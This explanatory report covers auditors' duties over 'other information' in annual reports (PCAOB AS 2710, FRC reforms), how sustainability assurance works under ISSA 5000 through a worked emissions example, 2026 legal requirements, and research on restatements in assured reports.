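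Investors supported a stronger duty because companies were publishing more and more information that nobody checked, as Brown explained in his 2020 statement. AS 2710 predates electronic filing, the rule that companies submit certain earnings releases to the SEC, and the spread of sustainability reports. Two groups that advised the PCAOB, one of them made up of investors, urged it to make the subject a high priority. They were especially concerned about "non-GAAP" measures, which are profit figures that companies calculate by their own methods. The CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, told the PCAOB in 2018 that investors were seeing a fast-growing number of metrics with little reassurance about their quality.

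Opponents raised three main objections, which concerned liability, cost and false comfort.

US securities law explains the liability objection. If an auditor publishes a finding that the chief executive's letter contains no material misstatement, an investor who later loses money can quote that finding in a lawsuit. An auditor who reads the letter but says nothing in public has made no statement to quote. The Supreme Court's much later Macquarie decision makes this difference between silence and speech even more important. Auditors might respond to the risk by doing much more work than the standard required, or by negotiating the letter's wording in detail with the company.

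The PCAOB accepted that its proposal would probably make audits more expensive. Companies would pay higher audit fees, and their executives would spend more time defending the text. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents US audit firms, sent comment letters in December 2013 and January 2014. In June 2014 it followed up with observations and recommendations from a field test in which accounting firms tried out parts of the proposals.

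The false comfort objection was that investors would mistake a limited evaluation for an audit of the whole document. Comment letters warned that statements about other information would confuse readers. The pump example shows that this concern is fair, but it supports the existing rule less than it may seem to. Readers may already trust management's prose more because an auditor's report accompanies it, so the auditor's silence can also mislead them.

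The cost and liability objections are stronger, because the proposal's benefits were modest. It would have made the auditor's existing knowledge more useful and forced disclosure of disagreements that AS 2710 allows to stay private. But auditors still would not have tested most of the non-financial claims that worried investors.

The PCAOB never adopted its proposal on other information. According to PCAOB's *Docket 034*, it issued a revised proposal in May 2016 and adopted a final rule in June 2017, but these dealt with the auditor's report and introduced critical audit matters. PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* on the revision said it would not change the auditor's role of attesting to information that management prepares. Other information stayed on the agenda as a separate project until September 2020, when the PCAOB removed it and said it would only monitor developments.

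Brown objected that the regulator had not adequately explained the removal. Its advisory groups had not met in public since November 2018, so they could not debate the loss of projects they had asked for. He was a dissenting member writing to persuade, but the dates he gives support his complaint about the process.

### The 2026 agenda

Other information is still off the PCAOB's agenda. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported in May that the board's new leaders had dropped almost all the rule-writing projects they inherited. In June the board asked the public for the first time which standards it should work on. *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* (Ho, 2026) lists the projects the board suggested, which included fraud, auditors' independence, critical audit matters and companies' breaches of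 the law, but not other information.

By November 2026 the PCAOB had turned the responses into an agenda, which it publishes in *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. The agenda has five active standard-setting projects, on comfort letters, independence, fraud, breaches of the law, and companies' ability to stay in business. Its three research projects cover technology, measures of audit firms' performance, and auditors' communications with audit committees.

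In 2020 Brown protested against the removal of three subjects that investors cared about. Two of them, breaches of the law and companies' ability to stay in business, have since been restored, and only other information is still missing. The PCAOB says it may later amend more of the standards it adopted in 2003, but for now AS 2710 remains in force largely as the profession wrote it.

### Why the UK shortened the auditor's report

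UK auditors already tell readers about other information, but in June 2026 the regulator complained that auditors' reports had grown longer and were often "filled with boilerplate language that adds little value for readers" (FRC, 2026). The SEC found the same fault in companies' risk factors.

Some of this wording came from the rules. A requirement that began in EU law makes auditors explain how far their audit could have detected irregularities, including fraud. According to the FRC's *Enhanced Auditor Reporting* (2026), critics widely blamed the requirement for text that gives readers very little insight. An auditor who has found no fraud can say little that is specific to the company about how the audit might have found some, so most firms use a template.

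The FRC consulted on changes from October 2025 to January 2026 and received 27 responses, 14 of them from audit firms and five from investors or their representatives. It then made three main cuts:

- For various matters that the law requires auditors to watch, they will report only when something is wrong, which the FRC calls reporting by exception. All 24 respondents who commented on this supported it.
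- Auditors can refer readers to the FRC's website for more of the standard description of their responsibilities.
- The explanation about irregularities will disappear from the reports on smaller companies. The FRC kept it for publicly traded companies and others of public interest, partly because some investors said that they used it.

Unless the auditor gives no opinion on the accounts, every UK auditor's report must still have a section on other information, in which the auditor states either that there is nothing to report or what is wrong. Auditors may move the description of their duties to an appendix or a web page, but they must state in the report where to find it. The FRC thinks readers need this description to know what to expect of an audit.

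Reporting by exception makes a report more informative if readers know that the auditor adds a paragraph only after finding a problem. Readers who do not know what auditors look for cannot conclude anything from a missing paragraph, so the shorter report relies on the web page, which few of them are likely to read.

The FRC also added requirements for auditors of companies that follow the Corporate Governance Code. They must describe how the company's internal controls affected the audit, which 17 respondents supported and nine opposed. They must also report very serious weaknesses in those controls. Ten respondents supported or partly supported that proposal and 16 opposed it, but the FRC went ahead with a high threshold for reporting. For large companies, the new paragraphs may take up much of the space that the cuts free.

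The FRC had also proposed merging two categories of other information, because UK auditors had been treating information required by company law differently from the rest. Most respondents who took a position supported the merger, but many feared that the draft wording would greatly expand the auditor's job because it dropped a reference to knowledge gained "during the course of the audit". Without that limit, auditors might have had to learn the rules that apply to every part of the annual report, including voluntary sustainability reporting outside their expertise.

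The FRC restored the limit and stated that auditors need not do additional work. American firms had the same argument with the PCAOB, with the same result. In both countries, the auditor's duty over the prose covers only what the audit of the accounts happens to reveal.

### What readers think the auditor did

The expectation gap is accountants' term for the difference between what auditors do and what the public believes they do. Companies can widen it, as in the PCAOB's example in *AI 20* of a management report stating that the external auditors "reviewed" the company's internal controls in connection with the audit. Auditors do consider controls when they plan an audit, but "reviewed" implies a separate check that did not take place. The auditor should ask management to change such wording.

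Auditors' own reports may have the same effect. *Revised auditor reporting standards* (2026), published by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, quotes Philip Lenton, an audit partner at Deloitte. He asks whether, once auditors start writing about controls, people will assume they have done more work on controls than they have. Some respondents to the FRC's consultation also feared that readers would take the absence of any reported weakness as assurance that the controls are sound.

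Since January 2026, Provision 29 of the Code has required boards to declare whether their material internal controls are effective at the end of the financial year. The declaration covers many controls, such as those over operations, that an auditor of the accounts never examines. The auditor considers only whether the declaration is consistent with what the auditor learned during the audit. A shareholder who finds the declaration in the same document as a clean auditor's report could easily conclude that the auditor has endorsed it. The FRC has published a "mythbuster" to explain that the auditor has not.

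The FRC disagrees with the firms about the new paragraphs. It argues that explaining how controls affected the audit will help readers understand the limits of the work. Both predictions are plausible, though the firms have an interest in theirs, since every extra sentence they publish increases their exposure to complaints. Both come from people who write or study auditors' reports professionally, and they do not show how ordinary shareholders read those reports.

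A simple experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could give three groups of investors the pump manufacturer's annual report, each with a different version of the auditor's report. The first group would get the American form, which does not mention the letter, and the second would get the international wording. The third would get a version stating that the auditor compared the sales figure with the accounts and did not examine the safety claim. Each participant would say which of the two claims the auditor had checked. If the second group was more likely than the first to think the auditor had checked the safety claim, the international wording would be increasing the misunderstanding it is supposed to prevent.

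Published auditors' reports are also a poor guide to how often the duty catches an error, because they don't mention errors that the company corrected after the auditor objected. If auditors found material errors in 100 draft annual reports and companies corrected 99, the published reports would show one. They would also show one if careless auditors had noticed only one error and the company had left it uncorrected. A low count could therefore mean that the duty works very well or hardly at all.

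Auditors face a similar choice when they find significant weaknesses in a company's controls. They must report these privately to the board or its audit committee, and they can also disclose them publicly in key audit matters, the British counterpart of critical audit matters. An FRC review found that UK auditors very rarely did so, so they seem to prefer the private channel. If they behave the same way over other information, the public doesn't see most of what they achieve.

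Regulators could learn more from the audit files they already inspect. ISA (UK) 720 requires the auditor to record the procedures performed on the other information and keep a copy of its final version. If firms also kept the first draft they received, an inspector could compare the two, count the changes the auditor asked for, and separate corrected figures from corrected claims. The proportions would show whether auditors improve the narrative itself or mainly make sure its numbers match the accounts.

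## How the assurance of a sustainability report works

If a company wants to offer readers more than the auditor's unpaid reading duty, it can pay an independent practitioner to test its sustainability report. The IAASB, which also writes the international standard on other information, issued ISSA 5000, a standard for this work, in November 2024. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025), it applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For a company that reports by calendar year, the standard will therefore first apply to the report on 2027, unless the practitioner adopts it early.

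Until then, practitioners can keep using ISAE 3000, a general standard that the IAASB last revised in 2013. It covers assurance on anything other than past financial information, so a practitioner can apply it to subjects as different as carbon emissions and data security. ISAE 3000 already contained the two levels of assurance and the tests for suitable criteria. ISSA 5000 adds detailed rules for problems common in sustainability reports, such as long-range forecasts and data from suppliers. A practitioner who follows ISSA 5000 does not have to apply ISAE 3000 as well.

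The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025) contains the IAASB's full text, with explanatory material that is much longer than the requirements. To see what the requirements mean in practice, suppose the pump manufacturer publishes a sustainability report that gives its greenhouse gas emissions as 100,000 tonnes, counting its factories and the metal it buys. The report also includes injury figures, a plan to cut emissions, and the sentence "We are a leader in safety."

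### Accepting the job

Before taking the job, the practitioner must decide whether assurance is possible. There must be readers other than the practitioner and the client who will use the conclusion; otherwise the work is consulting. The company needs a reasonable basis for what it reports, which normally means a process for collecting the data. The practitioner must also expect to find enough evidence and judge that the engagement will be useful to readers and not mislead them.

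The company must agree to give the practitioner all the relevant information it knows of and unrestricted access to its staff. If it insists on limits that would probably prevent the practitioner from reaching a conclusion, the practitioner must refuse the job unless the law requires someone to do it.

Suppose the pump manufacturer began keeping its fuel bills only in October. The practitioner could suggest a consulting project to build proper records, followed by assurance in a later year. But if the same firm does both, it may be checking its own work, which threatens its independence.

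Asking for limited assurance does not make up for poor records. Evidence has to be available at either level, because a practitioner doing limited work may still need to investigate further. Once the work has started, the practitioner must not agree to lower the level of assurance because evidence is missing, or to drop a figure from the engagement to keep the conclusion clean.

### Are the criteria suitable?

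The criteria for the emissions total include rules on which sites to count and how many tonnes of gas to assign to each unit of fuel. ISSA 5000 sets out five characteristics of suitable criteria. The examples in the table are invented.

| Criteria must be | What this means | Criteria that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | They produce information that helps readers decide | Counting only office emissions at a company whose furnaces cause most of the total |
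| Complete | They leave out nothing that could affect readers' decisions | Counting only the factories the company owns, when it also leases several |
| Reliable | Different practitioners would reach similar results | "Include all major sources", with no definition of "major" |
| Neutral | They are free from bias | Letting the company compare each year with whichever past year looks worst |
| Understandable | Readers can understand the information they produce | One score that blends emissions, water use and injuries in a way nobody explains |

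The practitioner can presume criteria are suitable if they are set by law or by a recognized body that consulted openly, unless something suggests otherwise. Criteria that the company wrote itself need a closer look, and the company must make them available to readers. The practitioner cannot give either level of assurance if the criteria are unsuitable.

The fifth characteristic addresses readability, which AS 2710 leaves out. But it protects ordinary readers only weakly, because the practitioner applies it to the criteria, not to each paragraph of the report. The practitioner may also assume that readers have a reasonable knowledge of the subject and are willing to study the report with reasonable diligence. ISSA 5000 doesn't require a readability score or a test on real readers.

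The practitioner has two other grounds for objecting to obscure writing. First, the definition of a misstatement includes information that obscures what the company discloses. Second, some reporting frameworks require "fair presentation", meaning that a company may have to go beyond the specific requirements to give a fair picture. The practitioner must then consider the report's overall presentation, structure and content. Other frameworks require only compliance with their rules, so the practitioner does not have to assess whether the picture is fair. But a practitioner who concludes that such a report is misleading must raise it with management and, depending on the outcome, decide whether to tell readers.

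### How big an error matters

Under ISSA 5000, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to affect readers' decisions. For figures, practitioners usually express this as a percentage, and the standard leaves the choice of percentage to their judgment. Suppose the pump manufacturer's practitioner chooses 5 percent, or 5,000 of the 100,000 tonnes. The practitioner also sets a lower threshold for planning the work, called performance materiality, at say 3,500 tonnes, because several small errors could together exceed 5,000.

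Other disclosures need their own thresholds. The company reports 12 injuries that caused workers to miss a shift. Since 5 percent of 12 is less than one injury, the practitioner might treat a single unreported injury as material.

Even for emissions, a percentage threshold is not always enough to judge whether an error is material. If the company had promised to stay below 102,000 tonnes, leaving out 3,000 tonnes would make a missed target appear to have been met. The practitioner could treat that error as material although it is below the threshold.

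The threshold doesn't depend on the level of assurance, because readers need the same information either way. Some frameworks require companies to report both how they affect people and the environment and how sustainability matters affect their finances, and the practitioner must then consider both. This is broader than the UK auditor's test for other information, which depends on the economic decisions of people who use the accounts.

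### Limited and reasonable work

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner breaks each disclosure into the claims it implies and assesses the risk that each claim is wrong. An emissions total, for example, implies that the company counted every site, copied each bill correctly and put it in the right year. For limited assurance, the practitioner assesses the risk that the total as a whole is wrong.

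| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Learns about them mainly by asking | Also uses other methods, such as inspecting records, and judges whether the relevant controls are well designed |
| Highest risks | Chooses procedures that respond to the risk | Must include direct tests of the data |
| A figure that looks odd | Asks management and considers whether to do more | Asks management and gathers evidence to check the answer |
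| Estimates and forecasts | Evaluates whether the methods are appropriate and consistent | Tests the method, assumptions and data, makes an independent estimate, or checks against later events |
| Managers who override controls | No specific tests required | Must treat this as a serious fraud risk and test for it |

At both levels of assurance, the practitioner must compare the report with the company's underlying records. A practitioner doing limited assurance work who finds signs of a material misstatement must keep investigating until it is clear whether there is one.

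ISSA 5000 does not define limited or reasonable assurance numerically. Limited assurance must be "meaningful", but it can range from a little more than trivial to just below reasonable assurance. Two companies can therefore publish the same limited assurance conclusion even though their assurance providers did very different amounts of work.

### The emissions total, with errors

The pump manufacturer calculated its total from 2,000 records of fuel, electricity and metal purchases. For simplicity, suppose that each record accounts for 50 tonnes.

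For reasonable assurance, the practitioner picks 100 records at random and compares each with the original bill. Six are wrong. Each comes from a site with two meters where a clerk entered only one, so the record shows 50 tonnes instead of 75. The six errors add up to 150 tonnes, or 3 percent of the 5,000 tonnes in the sample. If the rest of the records are similar, the total is short by about 3,000 tonnes.

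The practitioner also compares the list of sites with the company's leases and finds a workshop that the company forgot to count.

| Error | Missing tonnes | Share of reported total |
|---|---|---|
| Second meters, projected from the sample | 3,000 | 3.0% |
| Forgotten workshop | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| Both | 5,500 | 5.5% |

Neither error reaches 5,000 tonnes alone, but the practitioner must also consider them together, and combined they are material. The practitioner reports both to management and asks for corrections. If management refuses, the practitioner cannot issue a clean opinion.

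Suppose the company adds the workshop but argues that it can ignore the meters, since 3,000 tonnes is below 5,000. The practitioner should not accept this yet, because a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. Six errors in 100 records are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with an error rate as high as 11.5 percent. At that rate, 230 of the 2,000 records would be wrong and the total would be 5,750 tonnes too low.

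The practitioner could test 300 more records. If the error rate stayed at 6 percent, or 24 errors in 400 records, the upper limit would fall to about 4,200 tonnes, which is below the threshold. It would be better for the company to check every site that has two meters. Suppose it finds 130 faulty records and adds 3,250 tonnes, for a corrected total of 105,750. The practitioner must then do further work to see whether material errors remain.

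For limited assurance, the practitioner might ask staff how they compiled the total, compare it with the company's spreadsheet, and look at the trend. Last year's total was 98,000 tonnes and production has grown by 2 percent, so a total of about 100,000 looks right, but only because the company missed the same meters and workshop last year. The practitioner could find nothing suspicious and issue a clean conclusion on a total that is short by 5,750 tonnes.

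Comparisons like this are more likely to reveal sudden mistakes than errors a company repeats every year. A practitioner doing limited work can also examine individual bills, and a careful one might do so here, but ISSA 5000 does not always require it.

### What the practitioner publishes

A clean limited conclusion is a double negative:

> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the emissions total is not prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria.

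A clean reasonable opinion is positive:

> In our opinion, the emissions total is prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria.

The SEC's plain English rule bans multiple negatives in a prospectus summary, so it would not allow the wording of a limited assurance conclusion there. Removing the negatives would be a mistake, however, because "the total is correct" would claim more than the practitioner knows.

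If something is wrong, the conclusion depends on the type of problem and how far it spreads:

- **Qualified:** the report is sound "except for" a particular matter, such as the missing workshop.
- **Adverse:** the errors are so large and widespread that the report as a whole is misstated.
- **Disclaimer:** the practitioner could not get enough evidence, and the possible effects are too widespread for a qualified conclusion.

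The company's management must also state in writing that it has given the practitioner all relevant information. If management refuses, the practitioner must disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.

A limited assurance report must state that the level of assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable assurance engagement. It must also summarize the work in enough detail for readers to understand how much assurance the practitioner obtained. Limited assurance covers a wide range, and this summary is the best guide to where an engagement falls within it.

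The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) contains eight model reports, but for the summary of work it shows only where the section goes and what it should generally contain. The staff left out the details partly because they worried about encouraging boilerplate, which readers would find less relevant. This was sensible, since firms would probably have copied any model wording.

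Practitioners can also combine the two levels in one report. The pump manufacturer could buy reasonable assurance on its emissions and limited assurance on everything else, as long as the conclusion made clear which level applied to each part.

### "We are a leader in safety"

The practitioner could test the 100,000 tonnes because there are rules for calculating emissions, but there are no such rules for "leader". The company doesn't specify its competitors, the measure it used or the period. One practitioner might compare injury rates, another might count safety awards, and they could reach opposite conclusions, so the claim fails the reliability test. It probably fails the neutrality test too, because the company can choose whichever comparison favors it. More evidence would not help until someone defined what "leader" means.

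The practitioner will therefore usually ask the company to replace the claim with something measurable:

> Last year we had 1.5 lost-time injuries for every 200,000 hours worked. The average for the 40 members of our trade association was 2.0.

The company recorded 12 injuries in 1.6 million hours worked, a rate of 1.5 per 200,000 hours. The practitioner can check the injuries against medical and insurance records and the hours against the payroll, then read the association's survey to see whether it counts injuries the same way.

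Even the measurable version could mislead. If one of the 12 injured workers died, the rate would still be correct, but a cheerful paragraph that left out the death would give readers the wrong impression. Under ISSA 5000, a practitioner judging whether a misstatement in narrative text is material may consider whether the text's tone or level of detail is misleading. Graphs with misleading scales raise the same concern. The practitioner therefore has a basis for objecting, but two practitioners might still disagree about when a paragraph is too cheerful.

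The company may prefer to keep the slogan and exclude it from the engagement. The slogan then becomes "other information", which the practitioner only reads for consistency, much as an auditor does under international standards. This applies even if the slogan appears next to an assured injury rate.

The chief executive's earlier claim that the new pump "passed all its safety tests" is easier to check than a claim of leadership. The practitioner could hire an engineer to examine the test records, but would first have to evaluate the engineer's competence and objectivity, and would remain responsible for the conclusion. If an industry standard lists ten tests and the company ran nine, the claim is wrong. Without such a list, "all" may mean only the tests the company chose to run, and the engineer could confirm nine passes without knowing that there should have been ten, so the criteria matter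 as much as the engineer.

### Promises about the future

The pump manufacturer also plans to halve its emissions by 2035. The practitioner can test whether the plan has a sound basis, though nobody can yet gather evidence that it will succeed. Suppose the plan depends on replacing gas furnaces with electric ones by 2030 and on local power stations becoming cleaner. The practitioner can check whether the board has approved money for the furnaces, compare the assumption about power stations with official forecasts, and recalculate the expected cut in emissions.

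A clean conclusion on a climate plan means only that the company prepared and presented the plan properly. According to XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter, the IAASB added wording to the assurance report to make clear that the practitioner is not assuring the outcome of forward-looking information. In one of the IAASB's model reports, the practitioner warns that a climate plan relies on hypothetical assumptions about events that may not happen. The practitioner also warns that companies can use different acceptable methods to estimate scope 3 emissions, which come from their suppliers and customers.

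The practitioner must also look for bias across the company's estimates. Assumptions of cheap electricity, fast construction and low production growth may each be reasonable, but if every assumption makes the target easier to reach, management may be biased.

### Reports that show only the good news

Companies can often choose which parts of a report to have assured. Suppose the pump manufacturer buys assurance on its emissions, which are falling, but not on its chemical spills, which rose from two to five. Under ISSA 5000, the scope of an engagement may be inappropriate if, for example, it covers favorable information and excludes unfavorable information, as this one does.

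A company may have a good reason to leave its spill figures out of the assurance. For example, it may have only just started recording spills and not yet trust the data. The practitioner has to judge whether the reason is genuine, whether the assured part would still meet readers' needs, and whether readers would wrongly think the spill figures had been tested. If the scope is not appropriate and the company will not change it, the practitioner must turn down the job unless the law requires them to accept it.

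If the framework requires a company to report spills and the company leaves them out altogether, the omission is a misstatement that the practitioner can challenge. In a voluntary report based on the company's own criteria, the practitioner has to argue that the criteria are incomplete, which is harder when the company has defined the report's subject narrowly.

A claim of progress can also rest on a starting figure that nobody checked. A reported 4 percent fall in emissions, for example, depends on last year's figure as much as this year's. If the assurance conclusion does not cover last year's figure and nobody assured it at the time, the practitioner must say so in a separate paragraph. A reader who sees only the percentage will miss this warning.

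### Who does the work, and who pays

Accounting firms, engineering firms, certification bodies and other specialists can all use the *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (ISSA 5000), which the IAASB's page on the standard describes as "profession agnostic". Engineers may know more about furnaces, while accountants usually have more experience of sampling and testing records. ISSA 5000 requires the person leading the engagement to have extensive training in assurance and enough knowledge of sustainability to take responsibility for the conclusion. Their firm must also have a quality management system that meets the accountancy profession's standard or an equally demanding one.

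The company usually chooses and pays the practitioner, who therefore has a commercial reason to avoid upsetting it. ISSA 5000 also allows a third party to hire the practitioner. A law could have a regulator appoint the practitioner and charge the company, without changing the testing.

Independence rules are meant to limit the conflict. According to *Global Baseline Standards Sustainability Assurance* (2025), by the IAASB and the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), the ethics rules for this work are based on those for financial audits. The audit rules bar a firm from owning shares in a client, for example, and restrict the other services it can sell to that client. Stricter requirements apply when the client is a listed company or another entity of public interest, and the practitioner may have to state publicly that it followed them.

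Practitioners who are not accountants can follow other rules if an appropriate authority has decided that these are at least as demanding. An engineering firm, for example, cannot make that decision about its own ethics code. The assurance report must name the authority and, for a listed company, normally also the person who led the engagement.

The same firm can audit a company's accounts and assure its sustainability report. This saves time because the firm already knows the company, but it makes the firm more dependent on one client. None of these rules removes the basic problem that a company unhappy with its practitioner can usually look for another one the next year.

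### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union has the broadest requirement, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which obliges large companies to publish sustainability reports and have them assured. The first group of companies reported in 2025 on their 2024 data, but the EU has since narrowed the directive. A 2025 amendment postponed some start dates, and a second one, Directive (EU) 2026/470, took effect on 18 March 2026 (A&O Shearman, *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ*, 2026). Member states have until 19 March 2027 to write the reporting changes into national law.

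The new thresholds are 1,000 employees and €450 million in revenue, and the second group of companies will not report until 2028, according to Bardo's news digest *EU CSRD simplifications, CSDDD delays, Omnibus I finalized* (2026). Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained CSRD factsheet* (2026) says companies with fewer than 1,000 employees will get a voluntary reporting standard instead.

According to Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized*, the directive still requires limited assurance, but the EU has dropped its plan to move to reasonable assurance later. The European Commission was originally due to adopt a limited assurance standard by 1 October 2026 and, if a study found it feasible, a reasonable assurance standard by 1 October 2028. It now has until 1 July 2027 to adopt the limited assurance standard. In the meantime, practitioners can use guidelines that a committee of European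 audit regulators issued in September 2024. EU companies in the first group therefore have to buy assurance before the EU has a common standard for it.

The reporting criteria are changing too, as the Commission was due to adopt simplified European reporting standards by 18 September 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Omnibus I Directive Published* (2026). Shorter criteria should make assurance cheaper. But a practitioner can challenge an omission only if the criteria call for the missing information, so some omissions that would have been misstatements under the old standards will no longer count as such.

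Australia plans to go further than the EU on the level of assurance, though it requires reports only on climate. Under amendments to its Corporations Act, the largest companies have had to report for financial years starting from January 2025, and smaller groups join in stages. The company's financial auditor, not an engineering firm, must provide the assurance, though the auditor can use engineers as experts. The auditor gives limited assurance on part of the report at first, then reasonable assurance on the whole report for financial years starting from 1 July 2030.

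California regulates only emissions figures. Terrascope, which sells emissions software, explains in its *SB 253 compliance roadmap* (2026) that Senate Bill 253 covers companies with annual revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state. Starting in 2026, they must report emissions from their own operations (scope 1) and from the energy they buy (scope 2). They must add scope 3 emissions in 2027. Penalties can reach $500,000 a year.

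The California Air Resources Board, which administers the law, moved the first deadline from 10 August to 10 November 2026, according to Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update* (2026). It accepted these first reports with or without assurance. Reasonable assurance on scopes 1 and 2 and limited assurance on scope 3 are due from 2030, but Proskauer's *California's Climate Disclosure Laws* reports that the board still had to write its detailed assurance requirements. Business groups are challenging the law in court. In November 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a companion law, Senate Bill 261, but let Senate Bill 253 stand for now.

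The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. In 2024 the SEC adopted a rule requiring climate information in registration statements and annual reports, with assurance on larger companies' emissions. It suspended the rule when opponents sued, and in March 2025, under new leadership, stopped defending it. In July it asked the court to decide the case anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them* (2025) reports that the court refused in September because the SEC was responsible for deciding whether to keep, change or repeal its own rule.

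On 29 May 2026 the SEC published a proposal to rescind its 2024 climate disclosure rule (DLA Piper, *SEC published a proposal to formally rescind its landmark 2024 climate-related disclosure*, 2026). The SEC argues that it never had the legal authority to adopt the rule and that the rule is bad policy. No company ever had to comply with it.

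## What studies of sustainability assurance have found

Researchers have about two decades of evidence on sustainability assurance because companies were buying it long before the EU, Australia or California required it. Most of this evidence comes from companies that chose to have their reports checked, and that usually also chose the practitioner, the level of assurance and the topics. If their reports are better than others, the checking may have improved them, or companies that already report well may be more willing to pay for a check.

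### Who buys assurance, and from whom

The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the profession's global body, and two other accounting bodies survey 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions each year. According to IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026), three-quarters of the companies had some of their sustainability information for 2024 assured. The table uses further survey results from Morrison's summary, *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (2026).

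| Reports on 2024 | All 22 jurisdictions | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting companies that obtained some assurance | 75% | 88% |
| Assurance reports at the limited level | 83% | 99% |
| Assurance reports issued by audit firms | 59% | 32% |

The global share with assurance was only 51 percent in 2019. Much of the latest increase came from new legal requirements in Turkey and India. In the United States, assured sustainability information appeared on average 124 days after the auditor's report on the accounts, so someone who reads a 10-K in February may not see the assured information until June.

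Early buyers of sustainability assurance seem to have wanted to be trusted. Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria (2020), in *Sustainability reporting assurance*, cite a 2009 study by Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua that linked assurance to a search for credibility and legitimacy. The link was notable in "stakeholder-oriented" countries, where people expect companies to answer to workers and communities as well as shareholders. *Causes and Consequences of Choosing Different Assurance Providers* (2009), a study of 136 companies, found that those in countries with weaker governance were more likely to hire one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

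Companies that buy assurance therefore differ from companies that don't before any practitioner starts work. This selection effect complicates every comparison between the two groups.

### Corrections as evidence

Researchers rarely know a company's true emissions, so they cannot easily measure how accurate its report is. Many instead count restatements, which are changes a company makes to figures it has already published. Some restatements correct errors. In 2015 Givaudan, a Swiss maker of flavors and fragrances, corrected its 2014 figures for energy, carbon dioxide, waste and groundwater, and it credited EY's assurance work with finding the mistakes. Other restatements reflect a change of method, as when Dell restated some of its supply chain emissions in 2018 because it had improved its calculations.

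Most of the numbers come from two studies. The accounting professors Brian Ballou, Po-Chang Chen, Jonathan Grenier and Dan Heitger used KPMG surveys that recorded restatements for their 2018 study, which they summarize in *Sustainability assurance's link to reporting quality* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019). Michelon, Patten and Romi, in *Creating Legitimacy for Sustainability Assurance Practices*, searched the reports of large US companies for words such as "restated" and "corrected", then read the passages they found.

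| | Journal of Accountancy study | Michelon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reports studied | 2,339 from 42 countries, in KPMG's 2011 and 2013 surveys | 1,200 from S&P 500 companies, 2010 to 2014 |
| Reports with assurance | 848 (36%) | 290 (24%) |
| Reports with a restatement | 472 (20%) | 177 (15%) |
| Odds of correcting an error, with assurance compared with none | 1.87 times as high | 3.77 times as high |
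| Odds of a change of method, with assurance compared with none | 2.35 times as high | 1.72 times as high |

Odds are the number of reports that contain a restatement relative to the number that don't, so if 20 out of 120 reports contain one, the odds are 20 to 100. In simple percentages, 34 percent of the assured reports in the US study contained a restatement (99 of 290), compared with 9 percent of the others (78 of 910).

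In financial reporting, a restatement counts against the auditor, who should have caught the error before publication. Ballou and his co-authors treat restatements of sustainability data as a sign of improvement, because the systems that produce the data are new and someone has finally found the fault. Both readings can fit the same count. Suppose three groups of 100 companies published reports last year:

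| Group | Errors published last year | Corrected this year | Still uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Assurance that works | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Companies with bad data, and assurance that adds nothing | 80 | 12 | 68 |

The second and third groups both made four times as many corrections as the first. In the second group, practitioners found the errors. Companies in the third group found the same share of their errors as the unassured group did, but they had more errors. Researchers see only the middle column.

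Other findings favor the second explanation. When accounting firms did the checking, companies became less likely to repeat errors in later years, which would not happen if the practitioners added nothing. Pinnuck, Ranasinghe and colleagues, in *Restatement of CSR reports*, studied the world's 250 largest companies from 2006 to 2013. They concluded that restatements were more consistent with improving information systems than with deliberate bias, and that assured reports were more likely to correct earlier overstatements. Michelon and colleagues found that assured US companies corrected errors that had made them look worse than they were as well as errors that had made them look better.

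Following a reporting standard did not have the same effect as assurance. Ballou and his co-authors found that companies using the Global Reporting Initiative's standards, the most common framework, had 1.85 times the odds of updating their methods but were no more likely to find errors. The standards define what a company should count, but someone still has to check the figures against records such as bills.

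One weakness of these results is that the professors based their estimates for errors on only about 57 reports. Those were the roughly 12 percent of the 472 restated reports in the international study that contained only error corrections.

The other weakness is selection. A company whose managers care about accurate data may hire a practitioner and also look harder for its own mistakes. Companies do find some errors themselves, since in 25 of the 99 assured reports with restatements, the practitioner had not covered the corrected figures. Michelon and colleagues matched 186 assured reports with 186 unassured ones from companies with similar measurable features, and the link between assurance and restatements held, but matching cannot account for what researchers don't measure.

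### Corrections as a sales argument

Michelon and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. Sustainability assurance was a new and mostly optional service in the United States, so firms selling it had to persuade companies that their data was unreliable and that a practitioner could fix it. When a company publishes a correction, it supports both claims. They cite earlier interviews in which staff at a Big Four firm described deliberately pointing out the poor quality of clients' data to show the value of their service.

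The researchers tested this idea by looking at small corrections, because practitioners who cared only about accuracy would have little reason to press for a correction too small to affect readers. The odds of restating a figure by less than 5 percent were 2.80 times as high with assurance as without it. The smallest correction was 0.02 percent, which would be 20 tonnes for the pump manufacturer's 100,000 tonnes of emissions. Companies were also more likely to keep their practitioner after a restatement, and practitioners whose clients had restated were more likely to gain clients the following year.

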